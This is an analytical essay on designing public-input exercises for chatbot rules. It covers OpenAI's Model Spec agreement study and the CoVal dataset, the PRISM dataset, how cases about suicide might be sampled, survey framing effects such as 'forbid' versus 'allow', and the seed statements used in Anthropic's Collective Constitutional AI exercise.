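Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable contributions, such as "+1" or a demand that the chatbot both stay neutral and take a side. After this cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained, or about 15 criteria per prompt, so participants had probably written more than half of them. The scoring nevertheless favours the ready-made ones. To measure how well a reply meets the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues weight each criterion by its average rating *r* and the fourth root of the number of people *n* who rated it:

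$$\text{weight}=r\,n^{1/4}$$

A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average has a weight of 12, while a written-in criterion that its author rates 6 has a weight of only 6, because nobody else has rated it. Giving less weight to one person's idea is a sensible precaution, but a written-in criterion has only one rater because of how OpenAI designed the study, and other participants might have liked it just as much.

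Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full dataset, the answer should include relevant Islamic context, while under another it should avoid any moral or religious commentary that the user hasn't asked for. The core version includes neither. Its four criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. The shorter version is easier to apply, but it no longer shows that people disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

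In the follow-up study, scores based on the criteria predicted which of two new replies a participant would prefer with a little over 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But each criterion belongs to a particular prompt, so this result can't show what people would want in other cases.

### What 80% agreement measures

OpenAI's main finding was that participants' rankings matched its Model Spec about 80% of the time. The company chose the cases, so this figure cannot measure agreement with the Spec as a whole. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A different mix of cases would probably have produced a different average.

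Agreement with the whole Spec could be higher or lower than 80%. OpenAI deliberately chose subjective principles, and people would presumably agree more about routine ones, such as giving a direct answer to a simple question. They might agree much less about whether a developer may have a bot hide what it runs on.

The agreement figure also depends on the replies. People can easily agree on a ranking when one reply is helpful and another is insulting, but not when all four are reasonable. The figure depends, too, on GPT-5 Thinking, the model that ranked the replies according to the Spec. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Participants may therefore have agreed with the model partly because it had already learned what people tend to like.

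OpenAI used the disagreements mainly to find faults in the Spec, and difficult cases are better for that than representative ones. But OpenAI could hardly find a fault this way in a principle that none of the cases covered. It admits that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and Hitzig and colleagues write more specifically that the use of synthetic, value-sensitive prompts "shapes which trade-offs are visible". Participants also judged each subject in isolation, so they could ask for fewer limits on erotica, for example, without having to think about children's safety.

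Cases drawn from a rulebook are also unlikely to reveal which rules are missing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October update to the Spec, under which models should respect users' real-world relationships and respond safely to signs of delusion or mania. The February version had a general rule on mental health but did not mention delusions, mania or emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI used evaluations, user research and data from real conversations to find out where such risks arise.

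### Asking people for something controversial

Organisers can reduce their dependence on a rulebook by letting participants write the cases. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, did this in late 2023 with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations, two under each of these instructions:

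- Unguided: talk to the model about anything.
- Values guided: talk about something important to you or that represents your values, such as work, religion, family or politics.
- Controversy guided: talk about something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree.

Participants wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models, and continued with the model whose reply they had rated highest.

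The instructions greatly changed what people talked about. When asked for a controversial topic, people were more likely to raise gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict and abortion. When asked about their values, they turned to relationships, job searches and religion, and without guidance they turned to popular culture, recipes and travel. Of the 22 topics the researchers identified, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation.

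The ranking of the models changed as well. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Refusals lowered a model's ratings, which may explain part of the difference if some models declined contentious subjects more often. The same people took part in all three kinds of conversation, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the change. An organiser who wanted to know which model the public preferred could have got a different answer by changing one sentence of the instructions. The study did not ask participants to approve rules, so it can't show how much a list of rules would have changed.

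Which topics are controversial also depends on place and time. Participants from the US raised abortion more often than those from any other region, so the Meaning Alignment Institute's abortion case was an especially American choice. Kirk and colleagues collected their data within weeks of the start of the war in Gaza, and a study a year earlier might have had far fewer conversations about Israel.

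Asking participants for controversial topics brings up the arguments people already know about. Few participants would think to ask how long a chatbot should remember that a user once sounded suicidal, because hardly anyone has argued about it in public. People's own cases are also harder to compare. About 17 people judged each of OpenAI's prompts, but Kirk and colleagues usually had one person per opening message and had to search for similar ones. In one cluster, 14 people had asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not. The researchers found that people in clusters like this one still preferred different replies to the same question.

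### What people ask chatbots every day

The unguided conversations come closest to ordinary use, but people paid to talk to a chatbot may not tell it what they would at home. Companies and researchers have therefore studied real conversations.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. In the same research, programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4% (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*).

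Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations with Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted advice about what to do next, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. The ChatGPT figure counts messages rather than conversations and uses different categories, so the two figures don't show that Claude's users are three times as likely as ChatGPT's to discuss their private lives. A question about a job offer, for example, is a request for guidance but might not count as personal reflection.

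An organiser who wants cases that match real use therefore has to decide whether to count conversations or turns. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 2.96 turns for conversations about relationships and personal reflection, and 1.35 for translation. Sampling turns instead of conversations would more than double the weight of relationships relative to translation.

The organiser also has to decide whose use to count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that health and wellness was a leading personal subject in all four. Nigerians also often used ChatGPT for creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis for translation and religious questions, and Brazilians for self-reflection. Differences between individual users may be just as important. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) looked separately at conversations in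 which people treated ChatGPT as a companion and found that 24.3% of that use concerned mental health.

These statistics suggest that a sample of ordinary use would contain a lot of editing, explaining and everyday advice. Participants would have plenty to say about whether a chatbot is too wordy or too cautious, but they would seldom see a case in which a bad reply could lead to someone's death. The statistics don't measure how often people bring up contested subjects, since a request for information could be about bus times or abortion.

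### How many cases should be about suicide?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both estimates are rough because the company's detection system flags some harmless conversations and misses some dangerous ones.

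If an organiser drew cases at random from users' messages, on average one in every 2,000 would show signs of suicidal thoughts. About six in ten sets of 1,000 messages would contain no such cases, and getting 30 of them would take about 60,000 messages.

Severity can also count. If *f* is the share of messages that show suicidal thoughts, and *h* is how many times worse a bad reply is in those cases than in ordinary ones, an organiser could set their share of the cases at

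$$w=\frac{fh}{fh+(1-f)}$$

Everything then depends on *h*:

| How the organiser chooses 1,000 cases | Cases about suicide |
|---|---|
| By frequency alone | 0.5 on average |
| By frequency and severity, *h* = 100 | 48 |
| By frequency and severity, *h* = 1,000 | 333 |
| By frequency and severity, *h* = 10,000 | 833 |

Nobody has measured *h*, and each of these values is defensible. A bad reply to an ordinary message might waste five minutes, while a bad reply to a suicidal user might contribute to a death, so even 10,000 is not absurd. But that value would leave only 167 cases for everything else people ask. The formula is useful because it makes the organiser's judgement visible, but the organiser still has to choose *h*.

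When companies test their own models, they often use only severe cases. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to handle them badly. The new version gave acceptable replies 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous one. A test like this can show whether a model has improved where it was weakest but, as OpenAI points out, not how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

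A third option is to choose cases on which people disagree. If a share *p* of people prefer one of two replies, a simple measure of disagreement is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly. If 98% want the chatbot to refuse when someone asks for a method of suicide, that case scores about 0.02 and the organiser would leave it out. If 55% want the chatbot to give a crisis number at once and 45% want it to listen first, the case scores almost 0.25 and the organiser would keep it. The set might then include many cases about distress but omit those where nearly everyone agrees and a mistake would do the most harm. Readers of the results might also conclude that the public is more divided about suicidal users than it is.

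The organiser would also have to decide whose disagreement counts. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If clinicians' disagreement counts, some of these cases would be contested even if the public were unanimous. More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's 2025 work on this subject by writing ideal replies, rating models or giving advice. In later work, OpenAI consulted specialists about how much of a user's earlier conversations the chatbot should consider when assessing risk, and for how long. Clinical knowledge is clearly relevant to that decision, but so is privacy, and other people may have their own views on that.

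The public may also notice things about distress that a company's usual analysis would miss. OpenAI's 2025 study produced some evidence of this, although the rules on self-harm and mental health were not among the twelve principles. After reading participants' answers about one conversation, a researcher concluded that they would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The study's automated analysis missed this preference.

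### Which rule for which purpose

Choosing cases by frequency suits behaviour that affects nearly every user, such as tone, length and how often the chatbot adds a warning. It is also the only one of these rules that directly gives an estimate of how often people would be happy with the replies they get. Choosing by severity suits emergencies and firm limits, where preventing one terrible reply can justify thousands of slightly annoying ones.

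Choosing by disagreement is most useful when a company wants to know where a single default will leave many people dissatisfied, perhaps so that it can let users choose for themselves. It also saves participants from spending time on things everyone accepts. But organisers need to find out where people disagree before they choose the cases. OpenAI relied on its own view of which principles were subjective. It could instead have run a small pilot with a few cases for each of the fifty rules, then concentrated on the rules that divided people.

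A rulebook is a good source of cases for an organiser who wants to revise it, because each answer relates to a particular passage. Real conversations and participants' own cases are better for finding out what the rulebook lacks.

An organiser can combine these rules, because a type of case's share of the set can differ from its weight in the final result. Pollsters often interview extra members of a small group to report its views reliably, then reduce the group's weight in the national figure. An organiser could similarly include 200 cases about suicide in a set of 1,000 and still weight the overall result by real use. That result would be almost useless for judging the rare cases. If participants approved of 90% of the ordinary replies and none of the replies to suicidal users, overall approval would be 89.96%.

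## How wording changes answers, and whether discussion corrects it

After an organiser picks a case, someone has to word it, and people often answer differently when the wording changes. Survey researchers call this a framing effect. They usually measure it with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings of one question. Because the halves are random, a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

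### Same question or a different one?

In equivalence framing, the two wordings are logically equivalent. "This filter stops 90% of dangerous requests" and "this filter lets through 10% of dangerous requests" describe the same filter, so anyone who accepts it under one description should accept it under the other. In emphasis framing, the wordings concern the same decision but stress different considerations. For example, before asking whether a chatbot should help a man stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, an organiser could mention his right to run his own life or his risk of a stroke.

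Sometimes a new wording changes the question. Someone who thinks the man shouldn't stop may still want the chatbot to tell him how to do it safely, so they can answer "Should he stop?" and "Should the chatbot help him stop?" differently without any framing effect. To tell these possibilities apart, it helps to imagine a careful person comparing both versions. If the wordings are equivalent, she would have to admit that answering them differently was a mistake. If only the emphasis has changed, she might explain that one version reminded her of something. If the questions differ, she could point to the fact or decision that changed, and would have no mistake to correct.

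Organisers should worry most when equivalent wordings get different answers, because the result then partly measures the wording. A change of emphasis is harder to judge, since reminding people about strokes may well improve their answers.

### Lives saved and lives lost

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on equivalent wordings. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia chose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would kill 600 Americans if the government did nothing. One group of 152 was told that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would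 die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

In the first group 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to people's tendency to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise does not reliably protect against it.

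Another experiment in the same paper is more worrying for exercises that show people one case at a time. It asked 150 people to make two choices about money:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3% did the opposite. The opposite pair of choices has the same odds but leaves a person $10 better off in every outcome. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise judged each prompt separately, so they could have made the same kind of mistake.

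### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment on free speech. He asked half of his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Rugg thought that the word "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's textbook exercise *It Depends How You Ask*).

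Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found the gap again, although Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches. The gap also appears on other subjects. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, describes a 1989 US survey in which 19% said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. But the wording made no real difference that same year for a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Frankovic regarded double-digit differences as the exception.

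One possible explanation is that people hold the same attitude under both wordings but convert it into an answer differently. "Allow" can suggest approval and "forbid" sounds harsh, so people with mild opinions say no to both. Holleman (1999) tested this against the alternative, that the two verbs bring different attitudes to mind, and her results favoured the first explanation. This is partly reassuring for an organiser, since the wording has not changed what people value, but a company that turns the answers into rules still gets different rules depending on which verb the question used.

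Schuman and Presser also tested a much smaller change in 1974, using two versions of a question. One version asked Americans whether a person should be allowed to speak publicly against churches and religion, and the other asked whether a person should be allowed "the freedom" to do so. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding those two words raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. A gap of that size could remove a rule from a list like the one Anthropic took from its 2023 exercise. A rule with 90% support in each of the two opinion groups scores 0.81 for group-aware consensus. If support falls by six points in each group, the score drops to about 0.71, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

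Silber and colleagues repeated the "freedom" experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six, which included Britain, France and Sweden. They argue that the word has an effect only where people especially value freedom. If they are right, a wording that doesn't affect answers in one country may shift them in another, which matters for an exercise like OpenAI's, with participants in 19 countries. The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" seems more consistent across countries. A project that Silber and colleagues describe found it in 36 repetitions across ten countries and seven languages.

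The order of questions can have a similar effect. In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said the country should admit communist reporters when that question came first. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, probably because they wanted to treat both sides alike. Later researchers repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found a clear effect in about a third of them and when they combined all the samples. An organiser who asks whether a chatbot may joke about one political party could still get more tolerant answers by asking about the other party first.

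### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1985, 64.7% of those asked about "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little, compared with 19.3% of those asked about "welfare", according to Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*. The difference has lasted for decades. In 2018, the figures were 73.2% and 23.6%, according to Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*.

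Smith found that racial attitudes were about equally related to support for spending under either name, although many people had assumed that "welfare" did badly because it made respondents think of race. He thought "welfare" also made people think of waste and bureaucracy. He warned that someone who saw only the "welfare" figure might conclude that Americans were callous towards the poor, while someone who saw only the other might think ending poverty was their main concern.

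A question that names a problem to solve can also draw more support than one that names a remedy. In 2018, 54.7% of respondents wanted to spend more on "solving the problems of the big cities", while 21.7% wanted to spend more on "assistance to big cities". Smith and Son attribute the difference to the promise of results in the more popular wording. A proposed rule that a chatbot should "prevent self-harm" may likewise get much more support than a rule that it should "pass on conversations about self-harm to a human reviewer", even if passing them on is how the company plans to prevent self-harm.

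These may not be framing effects. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* challenges the idea that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same programmes. Someone who hears "assistance to the poor" may think of food banks and homeless shelters as well as cash payments. If so, the two halves of the sample are answering different questions.

A smaller change in wording may make no difference. In June 2024 the polling company YouGov asked 1,105 Americans about either "government welfare" or "government assistance" and found no significant difference. YouGov left out the word "poor" and asked mostly about the people who receive benefits and how well the programmes work, so its result doesn't contradict the older one, but it does show how hard it is to guess which words will matter.

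### How large the effects usually are

Experiments become famous partly because their effects are large. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on their behavior. The effects were small when people met competing frames, as they usually do in politics. Public exercises on AI collect attitudes and often give each participant only one description of a case, so the medium-sized effects are probably the better guide to how much wording changes the answers.

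Nobody seems to have published a split-ballot experiment in 2025 or 2026 on the wording of questions about how chatbots should behave. The closest study varied what people read before they answered. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version with human-like language, which stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a plainer version that replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them".

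Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The human-like language had little or no effect on their answers. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially. A single session can therefore change opinions about AI, but in this study it took new arguments to do so. Hou and colleagues asked everyone the same questions, so their result is more useful to an organiser writing briefing materials than to one writing the cases.

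Pollsters could easily run the missing experiment. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey on AI, randomly assigns people to one of two forms. Pollsters often use separate forms just to fit in more questions, but they could also word the same question differently on each form and compare the answers, at almost no extra cost.

### The three prompts, word by word

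The Meaning Alignment Institute used three cases for Moral Graph Elicitation, each worded only one way. All three contain details that could have affected the values people proposed.

The abortion message begins "I am a Christian girl", which identifies the user's religion and suggests that she is young. Participants therefore had reason to think about scripture, church leaders and parents, and might not have mentioned them to an adult of unknown religion. In several US states, a minor also needs a parent's involvement to get an abortion. Removing these details would change what the chatbot knows about her, so by the test above it would create a different case, not just a new wording. But the organiser chose the details, and a value that depends on them may not suit the many users who never mention a religion.

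In the parenting message, the son "refuses" to do his homework and the parent asks, "How can I make him behave properly?" These words imply that the boy is at fault and that the solution is to control him. A ten-year-old might also avoid homework because he can't read the questions or because someone is bullying him at school. A new wording could change the parent's interpretation while keeping the situation the same.

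The third message is "Can you describe what weapons the Jan 6th rioters used?" It implies that people used weapons, which is true, since courts convicted some of them of assault with a dangerous weapon. The word "rioters" is more contentious, because many Americans would call at least part of the crowd "protesters" and others would say "insurrectionists". A participant who dislikes the word may start thinking about political bias, though the user only asked for facts.

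The table gives a plainer variant of each message and what it might change. The last two columns are predictions, which nobody has tested.

| Plainer variant | Values it would probably make less common | Values it would probably make more common |
|---|---|---|
| "I am pregnant and thinking about an abortion. What should I do?" | Religious faith; guidance from older people | Her own choice; medical information |
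| "My son is ten. He isn't doing his homework and is on his computer most of the day. What can I do?" | Discipline; respect for parents | Finding out the reason; patience |
| "Did people at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 use weapons? If so, which ones?" | Political neutrality; challenging the user's language | Accuracy; completeness |

The prediction about faith seems the safest, because one of the winning values for the abortion case was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which seems unlikely to have won if nobody had mentioned a religion. The parenting prediction is less certain. Participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" even though the message was about making the boy behave, so plainer wording might produce fewer discipline cards without changing the winner.

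Wording may also have affected who discussed each case, since participants chose which case to discuss. Someone who objected to the word "rioters" in the weapons case could have picked the homework case instead, leaving the weapons discussion without some of the people most likely to disagree with the others.

The variants are plainer, but they aren't neutral. Some readers will find "people at the US Capitol" evasive, and saying "pregnant" without "baby" can suggest a side in the American argument over abortion. If an organiser can't find a wording that everyone accepts, they can use several that lean in different directions, such as "protesters" and "insurrectionists", and see whether the answers change.

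### What a reply should consider

A larger shift came from the sentence that followed each message. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote, "Say what you think should be considered in the response," instead of asking participants whether the girl should have an abortion or which reply was right.

People who disagree about abortion can agree on what a chatbot's reply should consider. Suppose one participant thinks abortion is wrong and another thinks it is the girl's own business. Both may say that the reply should consider her faith, the first hoping that it will dissuade her and the second hoping that the chatbot will help her make peace with her decision. A company still doesn't know whether the chatbot should tell her where to find a clinic. By the test above, "What should a reply consider?" and "What should the reply be?" are different questions, so some of the agreement may come from the change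 of question.

Klingefjord and colleagues would answer that the subject needed changing. They regard "Abortion is murder" and "pro-choice" as ideological statements, meant to justify one political arrangement over another, and think conflicts between such statements are often illusory. Their interviews were meant to reach the values behind the slogans. A good adviser could follow both of the resulting cards. The one that might start from a progressive's "pro-choice" has the chatbot encourage the person to choose without pressing an agenda on her, and the one that might start from a conservative's appeal to a religious leader's authority has it help her find people with more life experience.

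This reply is strong where it concerns a chatbot's manner. A chatbot doesn't have to settle the morality of abortion, and most people who ask a friend for advice would rather have attention than a verdict. The cards also list particular things to look for, rather than just single words like "faith".

The reply is weaker when the chatbot has to choose between actions, such as naming a clinic or not. "Help her find people with more life experience" could be a kindness or a way of delaying her until it is too late. Some slogans also express real moral beliefs. Someone who thinks abortion kills a child has not misunderstood their own values, and a card about listening may leave out what they care about most.

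An organiser could test how far the agreement extends by writing several replies that all follow the winning card, for example one with details of a clinic and one without, and asking the same participants to rank them. If Republicans and Democrats still agreed, the agreement reached through the interviews could guide how the chatbot behaves. If they split, the agreement would cover only what the chatbot should think about.

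The question changed in the same way between the team's two control studies on Polis. One asked for "rules" and the other asked what a response should consider. The studies also used different cases and opening comments.

### Does discussion correct framing?

Discussion may correct the effect of wording, since someone in the group may notice what the wording left out. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), using articles about a proposal to limit spending on American election campaigns. Some participants read an article that stressed free speech, and others read one that stressed the influence of special interests. They then gave their opinions without discussion, after talking with people who had read the same article, or after talking in a group that included readers of both articles.

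The articles affected people who had no discussion and people whose discussion group had all read the same article. The effect disappeared in mixed groups, so discussion corrected the framing only when it brought together people who had read different articles. When the researchers contacted people again about ten days later, the effect had faded even among those who had no discussion. This fading is little help to a public exercise, because the organiser records the answers on the day.

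In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman found that differences between logically equivalent wordings, including those of the disease problem, had much less effect on people's answers when they discussed the question with others who had seen a different wording.

People may not need discussion if they hear both sides. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued this in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). In their survey experiments, people who heard one frame moved towards it. Those who heard opposing frames together, such as free speech and public safety in a question about an extremist group's rally, tended to choose the side that fitted their existing principles. Amsalem and Zoizner found small effects in studies with competing frames, which is consistent with this argument.

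Talking about politics also increases political knowledge, according to Amsalem and Nir (2019), which combined 134 studies of 412,933 people. But the physicians who reversed their choices in the disease problem didn't lack knowledge, so better-informed participants could still be swayed by framing.

The organisers of a citizens' panel also frame the issue for its members, and Mauro Barisione argued in *Framing a Deliberation* (2012) that this can bias the discussion from the start. If every member reads the same briefing, the panel resembles Druckman and Nelson's groups in which everyone had read the same article. Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren, in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects* (2014), accept that people can't discuss anything without some frame. They worry about frames that stop people from responding to other reasons, but argue that a well-designed panel can overcome such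 frames.

How much a group can correct for wording probably depends on the subject. Americans have heard both sides of the abortion debate for decades, so a small group of them will supply the considerations a prompt leaves out. On a subject that people have hardly argued about in public, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, a group may have little to rely on besides the organiser's description.

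In most of the main AI exercises, participants had little or no chance to discuss competing ways of framing a question. OpenAI's participants in 2025 ranked replies on their own. Anthropic's participants in 2023 could read and vote on one another's statements, which showed them some competing frames, but they couldn't reply. Meta's forums did include small-group discussion, though all participants received the same briefing materials.

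In Moral Graph Elicitation, people talked to a chatbot instead of to each other. Afterwards they read stories, which Klingefjord and colleagues compare to deliberation because the stories explained why someone might move from one value to another. About 70% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% that they had gained respect for the other participants. But everyone who contributed a value to a case had seen the same message, so if the homework message made people overlook that the boy might not be able to read, the stories were unlikely to remind them.

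### A split-ballot test of an AI exercise

The homework case would be a good place to start, since its wording can change while the situation stays the same. An organiser would assign all the new recruits to this case instead of letting them choose, because the wording could affect who chose it. Half would see the original message and half the plainer one.

Before collecting answers, the organiser would publish a few categories, such as "discipline" and "finding out the reason". People who didn't know which message a participant had seen would then sort the cards into them. Fixing the categories first matters because Moral Graph Elicitation produced 85 values, and if an organiser compared all of them between the two halves at the usual 5% level, about four would seem to differ by chance alone. Finally, all participants would rank the same four finished replies to the parent, which would show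 whether the wording had changed how they wanted the AI to behave as well as what they wrote on the card.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who give a certain answer under each wording, the number needed in each half is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number depends mostly on how large an effect the organiser wants to be able to find:

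| Size of effect | Shares under the two wordings | People in each half |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" and "welfare", 1985 | 64.7% and 19.3% | 15 |
| "Not allow" and "forbid", 1941 | 75% and 54% | 78 |
| An invented ten-point gap | 55% and 45% | 389 |
| Adding "the freedom", 1974 | 71.7% and 65.8% | 965 |

A ten-point gap is a reasonable minimum for the test to detect, because a smaller one would seldom change which values rank highest. The test would then need about 780 people, fewer than OpenAI's exercise had. The original Moral Graph Elicitation study would have been too small to test all its prompts at once. Splitting its 500 participants evenly across three cases and two wordings would have put about 83 people in each group, enough to detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

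Testing whether discussion helps takes more people. The organiser would add participants who talk in small mixed groups before they write their cards, with half of each group having seen each message. The organiser would then check whether the gap between the wordings is smaller among these people than among those who worked alone. Because each gap has its own margin of error, showing that discussion removes a ten-point gap would take about 3,140 people in all, while a 20-point gap would take about 785. It would therefore make sense to run the simple test first and pay for the discussions only if the wording turned out to matter.

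## Prewritten statements and limited answers

After settling the wording of a question, an organiser still decides which examples people read before they answer, which contributions count as relevant and what form an answer can take. Anthropic and CIP made all these decisions in their 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI. They published most of the details, so outsiders can compare what the organisers wrote at the start with the final rules attributed to the public.

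### Before the voting

The exercise ran on Polis, an open-source voting platform. Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted Polis nationally, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). The 1,002 Americans who took part read that a team of AI researchers wanted its chatbot to behave in line with the public's values and would train it on the resulting rules.

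Huang and colleagues modified Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant everyone read other people's rules before writing one.

The team wrote 21 seed statements so that the first participants would have something to vote on. It tagged possible seeds by type to get a fairly even spread, including some that encouraged good behaviour and some that forbade bad behaviour. Eight of the final 21 had the tag "potentially controversial". Seven drew on the constitution that Anthropic's own staff had written for Claude. Others were new, such as "The AI should be obedient to the user" and "The AI should act in support of democracy".

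The team used seed statements because its pilots without them had caused confusion. But pilots that didn't screen participants for familiarity with generative AI also caused confusion, so it is hard to tell how much the seed statements helped on their own. Still, few people have written a rule for a chatbot, so an example must help.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation.

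### Did the seeds change the result?

Huang and colleagues call their choice of seeds subjective but think it unlikely that the seeds "made a material difference in the final output". They point out that the process ended with 275 statements and that only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

The point about early voters is partly right. Polis picks each person's next statement at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and worked out the intended weights from the source code. For the period that includes this exercise, a statement's weight was

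$$w=\left[(1-p)(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-n/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here *n* is the number of votes the statement has received, *a* and *p* are roughly the shares of those votes that were "agree" and "pass", and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates the opinion groups. The last factor favours new statements because it starts at 9 and falls towards 1 as votes come in. If *E* is the same for both, a brand-new statement is about seven times as likely to come up next as a seed that has 100 votes, 90 of them "agree" and two "pass".

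Later voters therefore saw proportionally fewer seeds, unless the team had changed this part of the software. But the seeds never dropped out, because any accepted statement may appear to any participant at any time, according to *Semi Randomly*, documentation from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. Early statements also have the longest time to collect votes. The average participant voted on 34 of the 275 statements, and would have seen two or three seeds even if Polis had treated all statements alike. The formula also favours popular statements, so a seed that people liked would have kept coming up. After ten votes, a statement that everybody has agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that everybody has rejected.

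A better test is to compare the seeds with the list the exercise produced. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains 75 principles, nine of which closely follow a seed.

| Seed statement, shortened | Did the seed draw on Anthropic's constitution? | Participants' statements merged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | No | 1 |
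| Don't say racist or sexist things | No | 2 |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | Yes | None |
| Don't cause harm to the user or anyone else | No | 1 |
| Act in accordance with universal human equality | Yes | 1 |
| Respect the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes | None |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | None |
| Don't act in a way that might threaten humanity | Yes | 1 |
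| Don't give information without being very confident of it | No | None |

About an eighth of the public's list therefore came at least partly from text the organisers wrote. One principle, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", appears word for word in both Anthropic's constitution and the public's.

The seeds did not do unusually well in the voting, though. Their success rate was 43% (nine of 21), and a little under half of all 275 statements reached the cut-off. None of the eight potentially controversial seeds appears on the list in recognisable form, although one principle mentions conspiracy theories.

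Five of the nine principles also had support from statements that participants wrote themselves. Without the seed about harming the user, for example, the list would still have said that the AI should never be harmful to anyone. The other four might have been missing without their seeds, but the final list isn't enough to tell because moderators removed duplicates. If a participant had independently written that a chatbot shouldn't endorse torture, the moderators might have deleted the statement for repeating a seed. Any such cases would be among the deleted submissions.

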